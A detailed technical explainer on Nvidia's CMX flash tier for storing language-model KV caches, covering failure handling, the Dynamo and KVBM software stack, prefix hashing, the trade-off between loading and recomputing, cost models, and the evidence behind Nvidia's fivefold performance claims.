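An ordinary storage system is designed to protect important data that may have no other copy. It writes each piece of data to several drives, or adds redundant data from which it can rebuild a lost piece. It also checks its drives in the background for damaged or inconsistent data, and keeps detailed records of what it has stored. All of this takes flash, processor time and electricity. Three full copies of 18.4 petabytes, for example, would require about 55 petabytes of flash and three times as much writing, which wears the drives out faster.

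CMX omits replication and background checks because the model can recompute anything that goes missing. Nvidia argues that these services waste power and add delay when the data is temporary. The cache is also simpler to manage than most data because the keys and values for a given text never change. Lockwood points out that the store therefore never has to coordinate multiple servers editing the same data. He thinks a large AI company could write its own software for this without much difficulty.

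Nvidia does keep the CRC. A damaged cache is more dangerous than a missing one, because the model could keep generating text from wrong keys and values without anyone noticing. Nvidia explains in its Vera benchmarks that a CRC only detects damage, and that a storage system needs redundant data to repair it. CMX doesn't need redundant data because it can treat damaged cache as missing and have the GPUs run prefill again.

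The same benchmarks cover Vera's speed at rebuilding lost data, even though the CMX store it controls has no redundancy. This is probably because Nvidia also sells the chip for other STX systems, which hold training data and company records that must survive a failure.

### When a drive fails

If a full 15.36-terabyte drive fails, about 160 million tokens of GLM-5.2's cache disappear, equivalent to 1,360 coding-agent sessions of median length. Users keep their text, but if they resume an affected session, the next answer takes longer to begin because a GPU has to repeat the prefill.

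A drive failure could affect many more sessions if the software divides each cache among many drives. Doing so would speed up reads, because a single SSD that delivers 10 GB per second would need more than a second to read an 11.3 GB cache. If the software cuts the cache into blocks of 256 tokens and scatters them at random over the 384 drives of an STX rack, a session of 119,000 tokens has 465 blocks, or an average of $\lambda=465/384\approx1.21$ per drive. When one drive fails, about 70 per cent of such sessions would lose at least one block.

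Software for running language models usually looks for an unbroken stretch of cache from the start of the text, and ignores everything after the first gap. If it does that here, the average share of a session's cache that becomes unusable is

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}\approx0.42.$$

The failed drive held less than 0.3 per cent of the data, but the GPUs would have to repeat 42 per cent of the prefill for the sessions that resume. The software can avoid most of this repeated work. The keys and values after a gap are still correct, so the software could recompute only the missing blocks. It could also keep each session on a small group of drives. With eight drives per group, one failure would affect only about 2 per cent of sessions.

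A failed enclosure takes 24 drives out of service, or 369 terabytes at the same drive size. Its data may survive if only the network connection or a BlueField-4 has failed, but the GPUs have to rerun prefill instead of waiting for a repair. Lockwood expects detecting such faults to be the hardest part of the software to get right, since a server that keeps waiting for a dead drive may lose more time than it would by recomputing the cache immediately. The operator also needs enough spare GPU capacity for the extra prefill, which for a median coding-agent request is more than a hundred times the usual amount.

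## How does saved context get back to a GPU in time?

Suppose a coding agent that uses GLM-5.2 has reached the median history of 119,000 tokens when it starts a test suite that takes four minutes. The GPU doesn't need the session's 11.3 GB of cache until the tests finish, and other sessions need the space. When the results arrive, the agent's program sends the whole conversation again with 875 new tokens at the end. The system then has to find the old cache and load it quickly enough that the developer doesn't notice the delay.

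Nvidia's software for this is Dynamo, an open-source system that runs language models across many servers. Dynamo coordinates engines such as vLLM, which do the computation on the GPUs. Five pieces of software together save and restore a cache.

| Software | Task |
|---|---|
| Dynamo's router | chooses the server that handles each request |
| KV block manager (KVBM), part of Dynamo | decides which pieces of cache to keep, copy or delete |
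| NIXL, Nvidia's transfer library | moves the data between GPUs, host memory and storage |
| Grove | chooses the racks on which to start the model |
| DOCA Memos, for BlueField-4 | stores pieces of cache in CMX and retrieves them |

In its June overview, Nvidia says DOCA Memos, Dynamo and NIXL together choose the tier for each piece of cache. Its Dynamo documentation is more specific and assigns the rules for reuse and deletion to KVBM. SemiAnalysis' *KV cache manager* also separates the manager that makes decisions from the transfer engine that moves the bytes.

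### Cutting the cache into blocks

KVBM divides a cache into blocks, each covering a fixed number of consecutive tokens in all layers. With 256 tokens per block, the agent's history fills 464 blocks of 24.4 MB each, with 216 tokens left over.

According to Nvidia's *KVBM Design*, a block fills up as the model processes tokens. Once it is full, KVBM gives it an identifier and registers it, after which its contents are fixed and other requests can use it. KVBM doesn't register an unfinished block, so the last 216 tokens will probably have to go through prefill again.

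The identifier is a hash, a short number computed from the text in such a way that different texts almost always give different numbers. Momento's *vLLM's Hash Chain and Why Prefix Caching Is Still Prefix Caching* discusses the usual method, in which each hash includes the one before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the tokens in block $i$, and $h_0$ is a starting value. The hash of block 300 therefore identifies the whole text up to the end of block 300. If two agents begin with the same 20,000 tokens of instructions, their first 78 hashes are the same, so the system can keep one copy of those blocks.

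Smaller blocks leave fewer tokens outside a full block but require more bookkeeping. A CMX store of 18.4 petabytes would hold about 756 million blocks of 256 tokens. Nvidia's messages about new and deleted blocks take about 100 bytes each, and an index with records of that size would need 76 gigabytes. With 16 tokens per block, the index would need 1.2 terabytes.

### The exact-prefix rule

A saved block is normally reusable only if all the text before it is identical. In the first layer of attention, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. That layer's output also contains information from earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from that output. From the second layer on, the keys and values for a line of code depend on everything before the line. If any earlier text changes, those saved values are wrong even though the line is the same.

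Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, complains that simplified explanations make KV caching seem more useful than it is. The exact-prefix rule is easy to overlook, and a tiny change to the prefix can make a large cache useless.

Suppose the agent's program writes the current time in the first line of its instructions and updates it with every request. The time changes from 14:03 before the tests to 14:07 afterwards. The first block now has a different hash, and so does every block after it. The store still holds 11.3 GB of cache for almost the same text, but the GPU has to prefill all 119,875 tokens.

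| Where the time changes | Blocks that match | Tokens to prefill |
|---|---|---|
| first line | 0 | 119,875 |
| after 20,000 tokens of instructions | 78 | 99,907 |
| in the new message at the end | 464 | 1,091 |

The last row assumes that the program leaves older times in the history unchanged. Under that assumption, moving one line to the end saves 99 per cent of the prefill. Cloudflare's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers using its hosted models, recommends this. Changing the order of the tool descriptions between requests would do the same damage as the clock. Nvidia's *Dynamo Blog* lists "prompt stability" among the lessons from running Claude Code, Codex and another agent, OpenClaw, on Dynamo.

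Researchers are trying to loosen the rule. Lockwood's *KV cache* mentions CacheBlend, which inserts saved keys and values into new prompts, and other methods that reuse the cache of a similar text. He warns that the more aggressively a system rewrites prompts to match saved ones, the worse the answers become.

### While the tests run

KVBM copies finished blocks to host memory as the model works, so when another session needs space, the GPU can delete its copy immediately. KVBM can also copy blocks from host memory to an SSD.

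KVBM doesn't write every block to flash, because writing wears the drives out. According to Nvidia's *KVBM Guide*, each block starts with a score of 1, which doubles when a request reuses the block and falls by 1 at regular intervals. By default, KVBM only writes blocks with a score of at least 2. A coding agent reuses its history at every step, so most of its blocks should qualify, but the four or so from the latest step may not. Those blocks are at the end of the history, so if they are lost, the GPU only has to prefill about a thousand tokens again.

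During a four-minute pause, the cache may not need to move to flash. In its November post, Nvidia describes keeping idle cache in the Vera CPU's memory during tool calls. The connection between that memory and the GPUs runs at 1.8 terabytes per second, and a quarter of that bandwidth would return 11.3 GB in 25 milliseconds. CMX becomes useful when the CPU's memory is full, when the pause is much longer, or when the session resumes on another server. According to Lockwood, OpenAI already keeps some caches for up to 24 hours by moving them to SSDs inside the GPU servers.

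When a tier is full, the software usually deletes the blocks that have gone unused for longest. Nvidia's *Agents*, a page in the Dynamo documentation, criticises this because it treats an agent's instructions like any other text. Dynamo therefore accepts hints from the agent's program about how to handle its cache. It is uncertain how much such hints help. In *agentic-kv-cache*, a developer who writes as gauravapiscean tested several proposed rules on 393 recorded Claude Code sessions and concluded that the simple rule of deleting the longest-unused blocks is "harder to beat than the papers suggest".

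### Matching the next request

When the test results arrive, Dynamo computes the new request's hashes and compares them with the saved blocks' hashes. The first 464 match. The router then chooses a server based on how much of the cache each one already has and how busy it is, according to Newsom in *NVIDIA Dynamo*.

The router often has to choose between a server that has the agent's saved context and one that is free. The server that ran the agent before the tests may still have the blocks in host memory but be busy with other sessions, while an idle server has none of them. Without a shared store, either the agent waits for the busy server or the idle one prefills the whole context. With CMX, the idle server can load the blocks over the network instead.

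*Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo* (Dhanani and Kosec, 2026) describes a Claude Code session with 42 calls to the model, in which the system read 891,000 tokens from cache and wrote only 76,000. Nvidia says on its developer site that, after the first call, 85 to 97 per cent of a call's input is already in cache if the call goes to the same worker (running copy of the model).

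The router's information can be out of date. KVBM sends a message when it registers or deletes a block, and other programs, including a storage company's software, can build an index from these messages. Nvidia's design document gives an example interval of ten seconds between sends. A block may disappear during that interval, so a block listed in the index is probably, but not certainly, still there.

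Grove makes slower decisions about which racks should run copies of the model, taking into account the network between the racks and the location of saved cache. In its January post, Nvidia says this lets work move to another server and still reuse its context. The router can only choose among the copies that Grove has started, so poor placement would mean longer routes to the data.

### From flash to GPU memory

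Suppose the router picks an idle server and the blocks are in CMX. KVBM can identify the blocks it needs, but not which drive holds them. DOCA Memos connects KVBM to the stored blocks. Nvidia describes it on the CMX product page as a software kit with simple key-value functions, so a program can store a block under its hash and later retrieve it with the same hash.

The request then travels to the flash enclosure by NVMe over Fabrics, the standard for using SSDs in other machines. The read command includes the memory address where the data should go. The enclosure's BlueField-4 writes the data straight to that address by RDMA and then reports that the transfer is complete.

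With ordinary NVMe reads, a program has to track where each block is on the drives, which is normally the filesystem's job. The key-value commands instead identify each block by a key of up to 16 bytes, enough for a 128-bit hash. The main commands are store, retrieve, delete and a check for whether a key exists. NAND Research's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* describes them as a good fit for the blocks that inference software uses. Nvidia's January post doesn't explain whether the SSDs carry out these commands or BlueField-4 translates them into ordinary reads.

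NIXL handles the transfer on the GPU server's side. It gives KVBM the same functions for host memory, local drives and remote storage, so KVBM doesn't need separate code for each. It also tracks how each server arranges its blocks. One server may divide a model among four GPUs and another among eight, so they split the same keys and values differently. The servers exchange descriptions of their layouts before a transfer so that the data arrives in the right places.

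When a model compresses its cache the way DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 do, every GPU may need the complete cache. By default, each GPU loads its own 11.3 GB copy, so eight GPUs would fetch 90 GB for our agent. In an optional KVBM mode, one GPU loads the cache and passes it to the others over the faster links between them.

#### Starting early

At 25 GB per second, the agent's cache takes 0.45 seconds to load. Nvidia addresses this delay by prestaging, which means copying the blocks into host or GPU memory before decode begins. *Unified KV Pooling to Accelerate Long-Context LLM Serving* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to hide the loading time.

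The software can start loading the saved context as soon as a request arrives, while the request waits in the queue. If our agent's request waits half a second, loading that finishes in that time doesn't add to the developer's wait.

It can also load one layer's cache while the GPU works on the layer before. If each of $L$ layers takes $\ell$ to load and $c$ to compute, the total falls from $L(\ell+c)$ to about

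$$\ell+(L-1)\max(\ell,c)+c.$$

GLM-5.2 has 78 layers, so each layer's saved context takes about 5.8 milliseconds to load. If the GPU needed 2 milliseconds to process the new tokens in each layer, overlapping this work with loading would cut the total time from 0.61 to 0.45 seconds. Almost all of the computation would happen during loading, but the GPU would still spend most of the time waiting for data.

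Both methods begin when the request arrives, though the system could have detected four minutes earlier that the agent would return. According to Nvidia's page on agents, current systems don't use signals like this, so they can't fetch a cache in advance. *Sutradhara* (2026), a research system for agents that use tools, starts prefill for the next step while a tool is still running. It processes the text that doesn't depend on the tool's result, then adds the result when it arrives. A system could also load cache from CMX during the tool call, but it would have to estimate when the tests will finish. If it loads the cache three minutes early, the cache takes up 11.3 GB of GPU memory for three minutes before it is used.

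Kang and colleagues also found that real software can be far slower than the hardware allows. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model on one Nvidia H100 GPU with LMCache, a widely used open-source cache manager, and switched on both loading methods. With 128,000 tokens of context, the first token took 30.7 seconds, including 13.8 seconds that the GPU spent waiting for cache. The full cache for this model at that length is about 13 GB, which two SSDs at 10 GB per second each could deliver in 0.65 seconds.

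One problem was that the software used only one of the server's two SSDs. The filesystem also took up 84 per cent of the time spent reading from flash, doing general file-handling work that the cache didn't need. Kang and colleagues spread the cache over all drives and memory modules and bypassed the filesystem. This made the first token arrive up to 4.1 times sooner, in under ten seconds. The test supports Nvidia's decision to let software request blocks by key instead of opening files, although it did not involve CMX.

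### Why decode stays in GPU memory

The GPU loads the cache into its own memory before decode because reading it from CMX during decode would mean fetching the whole cache over the network for every token instead of once. The next table shows the difference for a 70 GB cache, which holds a million tokens at DeepSeek-V3's rate.

| Where the cache is | Reading speed | Time per token | Tokens per second, at most |
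|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU memory | 19.2 TB/s | 3.6 ms | 274 |
| Vera CPU memory | 1.2 TB/s | 58 ms | 17 |
| CMX, using a server's entire 800 Gb/s link | 100 GB/s | 0.7 s | 1.4 |
| CMX, if four GPUs share the link | 25 GB/s | 2.8 s | 0.4 |

If the GPU read the cache from flash for every token, an answer of 214 tokens, the median for a coding agent's step, would take two and a half minutes at the link's full speed. Loading the cache into GPU memory first takes 0.7 seconds, and reading it from there for the whole answer takes another 0.8. Prestaging can't help a decode that runs from flash, because the GPU has to read all 70 GB again for the next token. A much faster drive wouldn't help either, since the network link is the limit.

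Models with sparse attention are a partial exception. GLM-5.2 attends to only 2,048 tokens at each step, whose keys and values total 184 MB. The full link could carry that in about 2 milliseconds, but the data is scattered through the cache in some 160,000 pieces of about a kilobyte each, and the GPU can't request the pieces for later layers until it has processed the earlier ones. SSDs are bad at such small, scattered reads. The indexer also needs its own data for the entire text in fast memory, which takes about 5.4 GB for a million tokens. Nvidia describes CMX as a way to move whole blocks back before decode.

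### Missing, late and damaged blocks

If block 100 of our agent's cache is missing, software that stops at the first gap can use only the 99 blocks before it, and the GPU has to prefill the remaining 94,531 tokens. Lockwood calls such a cache "perforated" and says the vLLM project is adding a way to recompute only the missing parts. For our agent, this would reduce the prefill to 1,347 tokens, counting the 256 in the missing block and the 1,091 that the GPU had to process anyway.

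A late block is harder to handle, because the software can't tell whether it will arrive in ten milliseconds or never. The GPU can work on other requests meanwhile, if there are any, but the developer has to wait. A sensible system would set a time limit and switch to prefill when it expires. Without a limit, requests can get stuck, as in a known fault listed in KVBM's documentation, where loading from disk "hangs indefinitely" and blocks them. The cause is a failure in GPUDirect Storage, Nvidia's method for moving data from drives directly into GPU memory. It typically occurs when the software runs in containers that hide the drive from it, and operators can avoid it by changing their settings.

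BlueField-4's checksum should detect a damaged block, but it can't detect an undamaged block returned by mistake, which could happen if two different texts had the same hash. In a store of 756 million blocks, the chance that at least one pair shares a 64-bit hash is about 1.5 per cent. With 128-bit hashes the chance is negligible, so they are worth the few extra bytes.

### What operators can install

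Much of this software, including Dynamo, KVBM and NIXL, is already publicly available, and moving cache between tiers works without CMX. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026) reports that Red Hat's version of the technique cut the time to first token from 60 seconds to 10 and raised throughput 5.8 times.

The connection to CMX is less complete in Nvidia's public documentation. The July 2026 copy of the KVBM guide, written for Dynamo 1.2.1, has settings for host memory and disk but none for CMX. Nvidia's *KVBM*, an overview from August, lists support for vLLM and Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, but not for SGLang, another popular engine. The design document includes remote storage, but KVBM treats it as a plain data store and has no information about its internal workings. The functions that storage companies would use to connect their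 products are "still being finalized", according to the same document.

Outsiders have therefore had to guess how the software layers fit together. Lockwood thinks NIXL probably sits on top of DOCA's key-value functions and KVBM on top of NIXL, which matches the order in Nvidia's January diagram. His employer, VAST Data, has described a different arrangement, in which its storage software runs on the BlueField-4 in each GPU server and presents the flash to NIXL as files. The data still moves directly from the remote SSD into GPU memory. KVBM can already write to shared filesystems, so a file-based product could work before Nvidia finishes its own interface. Lockwood also wouldn't be surprised if Nvidia built basic CMX software into KVBM.

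## When is loading saved context faster than computing it again?

Loading a saved cache shortens the wait only if the cache arrives before the GPU could have rebuilt it. For $n$ tokens of context, loading takes

$$T_{\text{load}}=T_0+\frac{ns}{B}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of bytes per token, $B$ is the bandwidth the request gets, and $T_0$ is a fixed delay for finding the blocks and starting the transfer. Computing the cache again takes

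$$T_{\text{compute}}=\frac{2Pn+an^2}{F}.$$

$P$ is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token. The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter adds one multiplication and one addition per token. $F$ is the number of operations per second the GPU sustains. The term $an^2$ covers attention, whose computation grows with the square of the length because every token attends to all earlier ones.

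### The break-even bandwidth

DeepSeek-V3, whose cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Suppose a GPU sustains $10^{16}$ operations per second. If we ignore attention, it needs 7.4 microseconds per token, so it prefills about 135,000 tokens per second. If we also ignore the fixed delay, loading wins when storage delivers the cache faster than that:

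$$B^*=\frac{sF}{2P}=\frac{70{,}272\times10^{16}}{2\times37\times10^{9}}\approx9.5\text{ GB per second.}$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the number of tokens. When all four GPUs in a server load at once, CMX's network link gives each of them up to 25 GB per second, 2.6 times the threshold. A single SSD at 10 GB per second would barely exceed the threshold.

The assumed GPU is very fast by current standards. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (Ibrahim, 2026) measured a combined 52,200 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 on eight B300 GPUs. That model's cache takes 48,400 bytes per token in 8-bit form, so the whole server would need to load only 2.53 GB per second to match the speed of computing the cache again.

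### What moves the threshold

With attention included, the threshold becomes

$$B^*(n)=\frac{sF}{2P+an}.$$

As *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains, $a$ depends on the model's layers and heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head uses keys of 192 numbers and values of 128, so $a=61\times128\times(192+128)$, or about 2.5 million. At 30,000 tokens, attention takes as much work as everything else combined.

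| Case | Loading wins above |
|---|---|
| Basic example, without attention | 9.5 GB/s |
| 1 byte per cached number instead of 2 | 4.7 GB/s |
| Four times as much cache per token | 38 GB/s |
| GPU twice as fast | 19 GB/s |
| 10,000 tokens, with attention | 7.1 GB/s |
| 119,000 tokens, with attention | 1.9 GB/s |

For the median coding-agent history of 119,000 tokens, the GPU would need 4.4 seconds to recompute the cache, while CMX could deliver it in 0.33 seconds. Sparse attention reduces this advantage because it makes a long text take much less work to recompute.

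Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi (2026), in *Building py-kvcache*, measured how context length affects the comparison, using Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on an Nvidia H100. For loading to match the speed of recomputing, storage had to deliver 23.2 GB per second at about 1,000 tokens, 10.4 at 8,000 and 3.5 at 80,000. Their SSD path delivered 9 to 12 GB per second, so loading was faster from about 8,000 tokens upwards. With a mid-range drive, loading was faster only from about 32,000 tokens.

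As GPUs get faster, loading saved context loses some of its speed advantage over recomputing it unless network bandwidth grows at the same rate, and so far it hasn't. In *DualPath* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at DeepSeek, calculate that network bandwidth relative to computing speed fell by a factor of 14.4 between Nvidia's Ampere and Blackwell generations. In the Hopper servers they describe, eight GPUs share a storage link of up to 400 gigabits per second, or 6.25 GB per second per GPU. CMX's link gives each GPU four times as much.

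### Fixed delays and small reads

Even with bandwidth above the threshold, loading is slower than recomputing if the fixed delay is too long. Ibrahim's server could recompute a 16,000-token prompt in 0.31 seconds. Loading the prompt's cache from the memory of one remote server, at 1.71 GB per second, took 0.88 seconds. Ibrahim then spread the cache over eight such servers and reached 10.76 GB per second, four times the threshold, but loading still took 0.40 seconds.

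The transfer took only 0.07 of those 0.40 seconds. The other 0.33 seconds were spent on scheduling, processing the few uncached tokens and distributing the pieces among the GPUs. With such a delay, loading saved context can't be faster than recomputing it for prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens, whatever the bandwidth. Ibrahim inferred this limit from prompts of about 16,000 tokens and did not test it at other lengths.

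In the DeepSeek-V3 example, with a fixed delay of 0.33 seconds, loading at 25 GB per second would be faster than recomputing only above about 28,000 tokens. With a delay of 0.01 seconds, the minimum would be about 2,000 tokens. For medium-length prompts, better software may therefore help more than faster drives.

Small reads can also waste time. The 119,000-token history takes up 8.4 GB. If software fetched it in 4-kibibyte pieces and waited 100 microseconds for each one before requesting the next, the waits alone would total more than three minutes. They would total 0.8 seconds with 1-mebibyte pieces and 0.05 seconds with 256-token blocks. Kanichai and colleagues found that a single thread reading 1 mebibyte at a time could nearly saturate a drive.

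A bug in llm-d, an open-source cache system, made it move about 10 GB for every 4.4 GB of useful cache. Until the developers fixed the bug, storage needed more than twice the bandwidth for loading to be as fast as recomputing.

### Many requests on one link

If several requests load at once, each gets a smaller share of the link. Recomputing them would also divide the GPU's time, so the fair comparison is between the link's total bandwidth and the GPU's total computing speed. If all 1,152 GPUs in a pod with a single STX rack loaded at once, each could get only 5.6 GB per second. At that rate, loading is faster for the example GPU only when the context is longer than about 21,000 tokens.

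Even when loading each context is faster than recomputing it, the link can limit the whole system. In the coding tasks that Wu and colleagues recorded, the average context had 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new, so the GPU had little to compute for each cache it loaded. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3 has to load 4.8 to 5.8 GB of 8-bit cache for every $10^{15}$ operations on new tokens. To stay busy with prefill, the example GPU would need to load 48 to 58 GB per second, about twice what it gets from CMX when neighbouring GPUs are also loading. With DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention, it would need 130 to 360 GB per second. When GPUs are idle and the link is full, it might make sense for a scheduler to recompute some contexts that would normally be faster to load.

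If requests need data faster than the link can deliver it, the queue keeps growing. In one of Ibrahim's tests, 1.21 requests arrived per second and each needed 0.79 GB, for a total of about 0.96 GB per second, but the storage server delivered less than 0.9 GB per second. The software also stopped all eight GPUs during each load. The median delay rose from 3.5 seconds in the first third of the test to 52 seconds in the last, with the GPUs only 7 per cent busy. Recomputing the same prompts took a median of 0.31 seconds.

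### Loading while something else happens

Loading while a request waits in the queue lowers the bandwidth needed to beat computing. If the wait is $W$, loading finishes first whenever $T_{\text{load}}<W+T_{\text{compute}}$. With a wait of half a second, the threshold for 10,000 tokens in the DeepSeek-V3 example falls from 7.1 to 1.2 GB per second. Kanichai and colleagues changed vLLM to read from disk during this wait, and the first token arrived 1.66 times sooner at about 40,000 tokens and 1.34 times sooner at 80,000.

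The GPU can also compute the start of the text while storage delivers the rest. Suppose a 119,000-token history loads at the break-even speed of 1.9 GB per second, so that either method alone takes 4.4 seconds. Using both would take 1.8 seconds, with the GPU computing the first 71,000 tokens and storage delivering the other 48,000. The GPU can process more than half the tokens in that time because early tokens have less preceding text to attend to.

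The best split between loading and recomputing depends on how fast the storage is. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes a scheduler that measures the storage path and recomputes more when that path is slow. But on a busy GPU, loading everything may be better even if it takes slightly longer, because the GPU can work on other requests in the meantime.

### Blocks that nobody reads again

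So far, the cache was already in storage. Somebody also has to pay for writing it, including the blocks that no request ever uses. If $h$ is the average number of times that requests load a stored token, storing pays when

$$h\,(C_{\text{compute}}-C_{\text{load}})>C_{\text{write}},$$

where each $C$ is a cost per token. The first prefill doesn't count, because the model needed it to answer the original request. It does count if an operator prepares a cache in advance. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) covers that case and finds that the cache must serve at least $C_{\text{compute}}/(C_{\text{compute}}-C_{\text{load}})$ requests, which is always more than one.

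Saving context wears out flash even if the context is never read again. *MatKV*, a 2025 paper by Shin, Park and colleagues, some of whom work for the drive maker Samsung, gives 2025 prices of \$50,000 for a GPU and \$0.10 per gigabyte for flash. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that both last five years and that the drive can withstand one full overwrite per day. Writing the 119,000-token history then wears out about \$0.0005 worth of flash, while recomputing it would take about \$0.0014 worth of GPU time. If loading costs almost nothing, saving such histories is worth the cost when at least a third of them are read again.

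Short texts must be reused more often to justify storing them, because the GPU does less work to recompute each token. Without the attention term, writing a token costs 1.6 times as much as computing it, so requests would have to load it at least 1.6 times on average to break even. These figures exclude power, networking and the flash enclosures. A slower GPU at the same price would make storage comparatively cheaper.

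Some caches are unlikely to be reused. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) studied two production coding agents, and in one of them subagents accounted for up to 86.5 per cent of model runs. Some subagents discard their context after a single run, so any cache they don't share is useless afterwards.

Irawan and colleagues describe systems that copy every block to flash immediately, even if the block is reused only while host memory still holds a copy. Waiting until host memory is full avoids these unnecessary writes, but the system may still save blocks that no one will need. KVBM writes only blocks that have been reused, which reduces both kinds of waste.

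### Hit rate and time between turns

Hit rates differ widely between applications. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed 121 million model calls at Microsoft. The cache supplied 27 per cent of input tokens in enterprise chat, 50 per cent in a coding agent and 80 per cent in a research agent. Zhu and colleagues found 95.7 per cent for the developers they studied. These rates come from real systems, so they also reflect how long each provider keeps its caches and where it sends requests.

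A high hit rate alone doesn't justify flash, because faster memory may already serve most of the hits. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines two Alibaba clusters for coding agents, where more than 80 per cent of the input was reusable and about 90 per cent of reuses came within roughly 100 seconds.

Longer pauses still cause a lot of recomputation. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the cache hit rate was 97.5 per cent when a tool result triggered the next run, but 84.4 per cent when a person did. Keeping caches for an hour instead of five minutes adds only about five percentage points to the overall hit rate, but they estimate it would cut prefill from 7.4 to 1.8 times the unavoidable minimum.

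Keeping idle caches for much longer than an hour may do little to reduce recomputation. In Microsoft's research agent, 4.53 per cent of calls would have to recompute their context if the system deleted caches after an idle hour, compared with 4.07 per cent if it kept them until the session's last call. Keeping them until the last call would require 3.6 times as much storage at its peak.

A document that many people ask about can justify a longer wait. Shin and colleagues compare the price of the GPU time with the price of the flash the cache occupies. If both devices last equally long, storage is cheaper as long as requests arrive no further apart than

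$$T=\frac{\text{GPU price}\times T_{\text{compute}}}{\text{flash price per byte}\times ns}.$$

In Shin and colleagues' example, an H100 takes half a second to process a 1,024-token document with Llama 3.1 70B and produces 250 MB of cache. At the prices above, $T$ is a million seconds, or 11.6 days, which they round to a "ten-day rule". For a 50,000-token document in the DeepSeek-V3 example, $T$ is 1.6 days because the assumed GPU is much faster. The rule leaves out the cost of moving data. *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (2025) criticises the same omission in the older database rule on which theirs is based.

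The next table applies the DeepSeek-V3 example to three cases, with a bandwidth of 25 GB per second and a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds. The hit rates for chat include the 54 to 62 per cent that Wang, Lin and colleagues cite from earlier work.

| Case | Saved tokens | Load | Recompute | Published hit rates | When flash pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 2,000 | 0.016 s | 0.016 s | 27–62% | rarely |
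| Coding agent | 119,000 | 0.34 s | 4.4 s | 50–96% | after pauses too long for host memory, or on another server |
| Shared long document | 50,000 | 0.15 s | 1.0 s | depends on the number of readers | if requests come at least every 1.6 days |

Users may rarely retrieve a document even if it is shared. When Shin and colleagues simulated a million searches in a collection of nine million passages, only about a tenth of the passages came up more than once. An operator who prepared a cache for every passage would waste most of the work. The exact-prefix rule also limits reuse, because it normally requires the document to come at the beginning of the prompt.

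Kanichai and colleagues replayed requests from Alibaba's cloud on an H100 with small models and found that flash storage did not improve the time to first token. The average request was shorter than the break-even length, and GPU memory alone could hold enough of the reusable cache. The same requests did benefit from flash on a weaker GPU with less memory. Their software therefore measures the break-even length for each combination of model and hardware in advance, and recomputes anything shorter.

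Even short pauses can justify a shared store if sessions move between servers. In Microsoft's research agent, reuse averaged 89 per cent when consecutive calls went to the same deployment, a separately running copy of the model. It fell to 29 per cent when a call to the same model went to another deployment in the region. Arya and colleagues estimate that 20.2 per cent of calls in the busiest hour must recompute their context, even with unlimited memory, if deployments can't share caches, compared with 5.4 per cent if they can. CMX could prevent some of this extra recomputation, but only for deployments that can reach the same store.

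## What supports the claim of five times the speed and power efficiency?

Nvidia has said since January 2026 that CMX is up to five times as fast and five times as power-efficient as traditional storage. None of the documents that contain the claim includes a test result. A fivefold gain in speed is possible if the GPUs would otherwise spend most of their time recomputing context or waiting for it. Companies that tested comparable storage on other GPUs reported gains of roughly two to ten times, mostly over systems that kept no context outside GPU memory.

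### The claims

The table draws on Nvidia's January technical post, CES keynote report, March press release and June solution overview.

| Published in 2026 | Product | Claim | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, technical post | CMX | up to 5x tokens per second | traditional storage |
| January, technical post | CMX | up to 5x power efficiency | general-purpose storage |
| January, CES report | CMX | 5x performance per dollar of ownership cost | not stated |
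| March, press release | CMX | up to 5x tokens per second | traditional storage |
| March, press release | STX | up to 4x energy efficiency | traditional CPU architectures for storage |
| March, press release | STX | 2x pages of company data ingested per second | not stated |
| June, overview | CMX | up to 5x tokens per second and 5x power efficiency | traditional storage-based approaches |

Nvidia does not disclose the baseline storage system, the model, the context lengths or the hit rate in any of these documents. Nvidia's CMX product page repeats "up to 5x" without a footnote. VentureBeat noticed the missing baseline in March and advised companies to identify it before relying on the numbers.

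Nvidia does give such details for other products. It projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt when its NVL72 rack works with Groq processors. A note on the rack's web page lists the models and the amount of cached context, such as Kimi K2.5 with 128,000 tokens and a 2-trillion-parameter model with 400,000.

The fivefold figure is probably a projection. Between January and March, Nvidia changed both the CPU that controls the drives and the number of BlueField-4 chips per enclosure, but the claimed speed-up did not change. The January post says that CMX "is designed to" reduce stalls and idle time, and the March press release lists the performance of Nvidia's products among its forward-looking statements.

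### What each number compares

Tokens per second measures the output of the whole system, so the gain depends on what the GPUs did before CMX. "Traditional storage" could mean that the old system saved its KV cache on an ordinary shared store and loaded it from there, in which case CMX can only remove the extra time the slower store took. The term could also mean that the old system had ordinary storage but didn't use it for cache, and recomputed any context that no longer fitted in memory. The gain would then include all the time saved by avoiding that recomputation, although any sufficiently fast store would avoid it too.

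Nvidia's explanation doesn't make clear which comparison it means, because the January post attributes the gain to both fewer stalls and less recomputation. Tom's Hardware describes the gain as the effect of deploying an STX rack alongside the compute racks, which sounds more like a comparison with having no context store.

The power claim is also ambiguous. In January, Nvidia attributed the efficiency to CMX's lack of x86 storage controllers and data-protection services. This explanation concerns the energy needed to save and return a given amount of cache. A table in the June overview likewise limits the claim to "KV cache operations", but the main text applies it to long-context and agentic inference as a whole.

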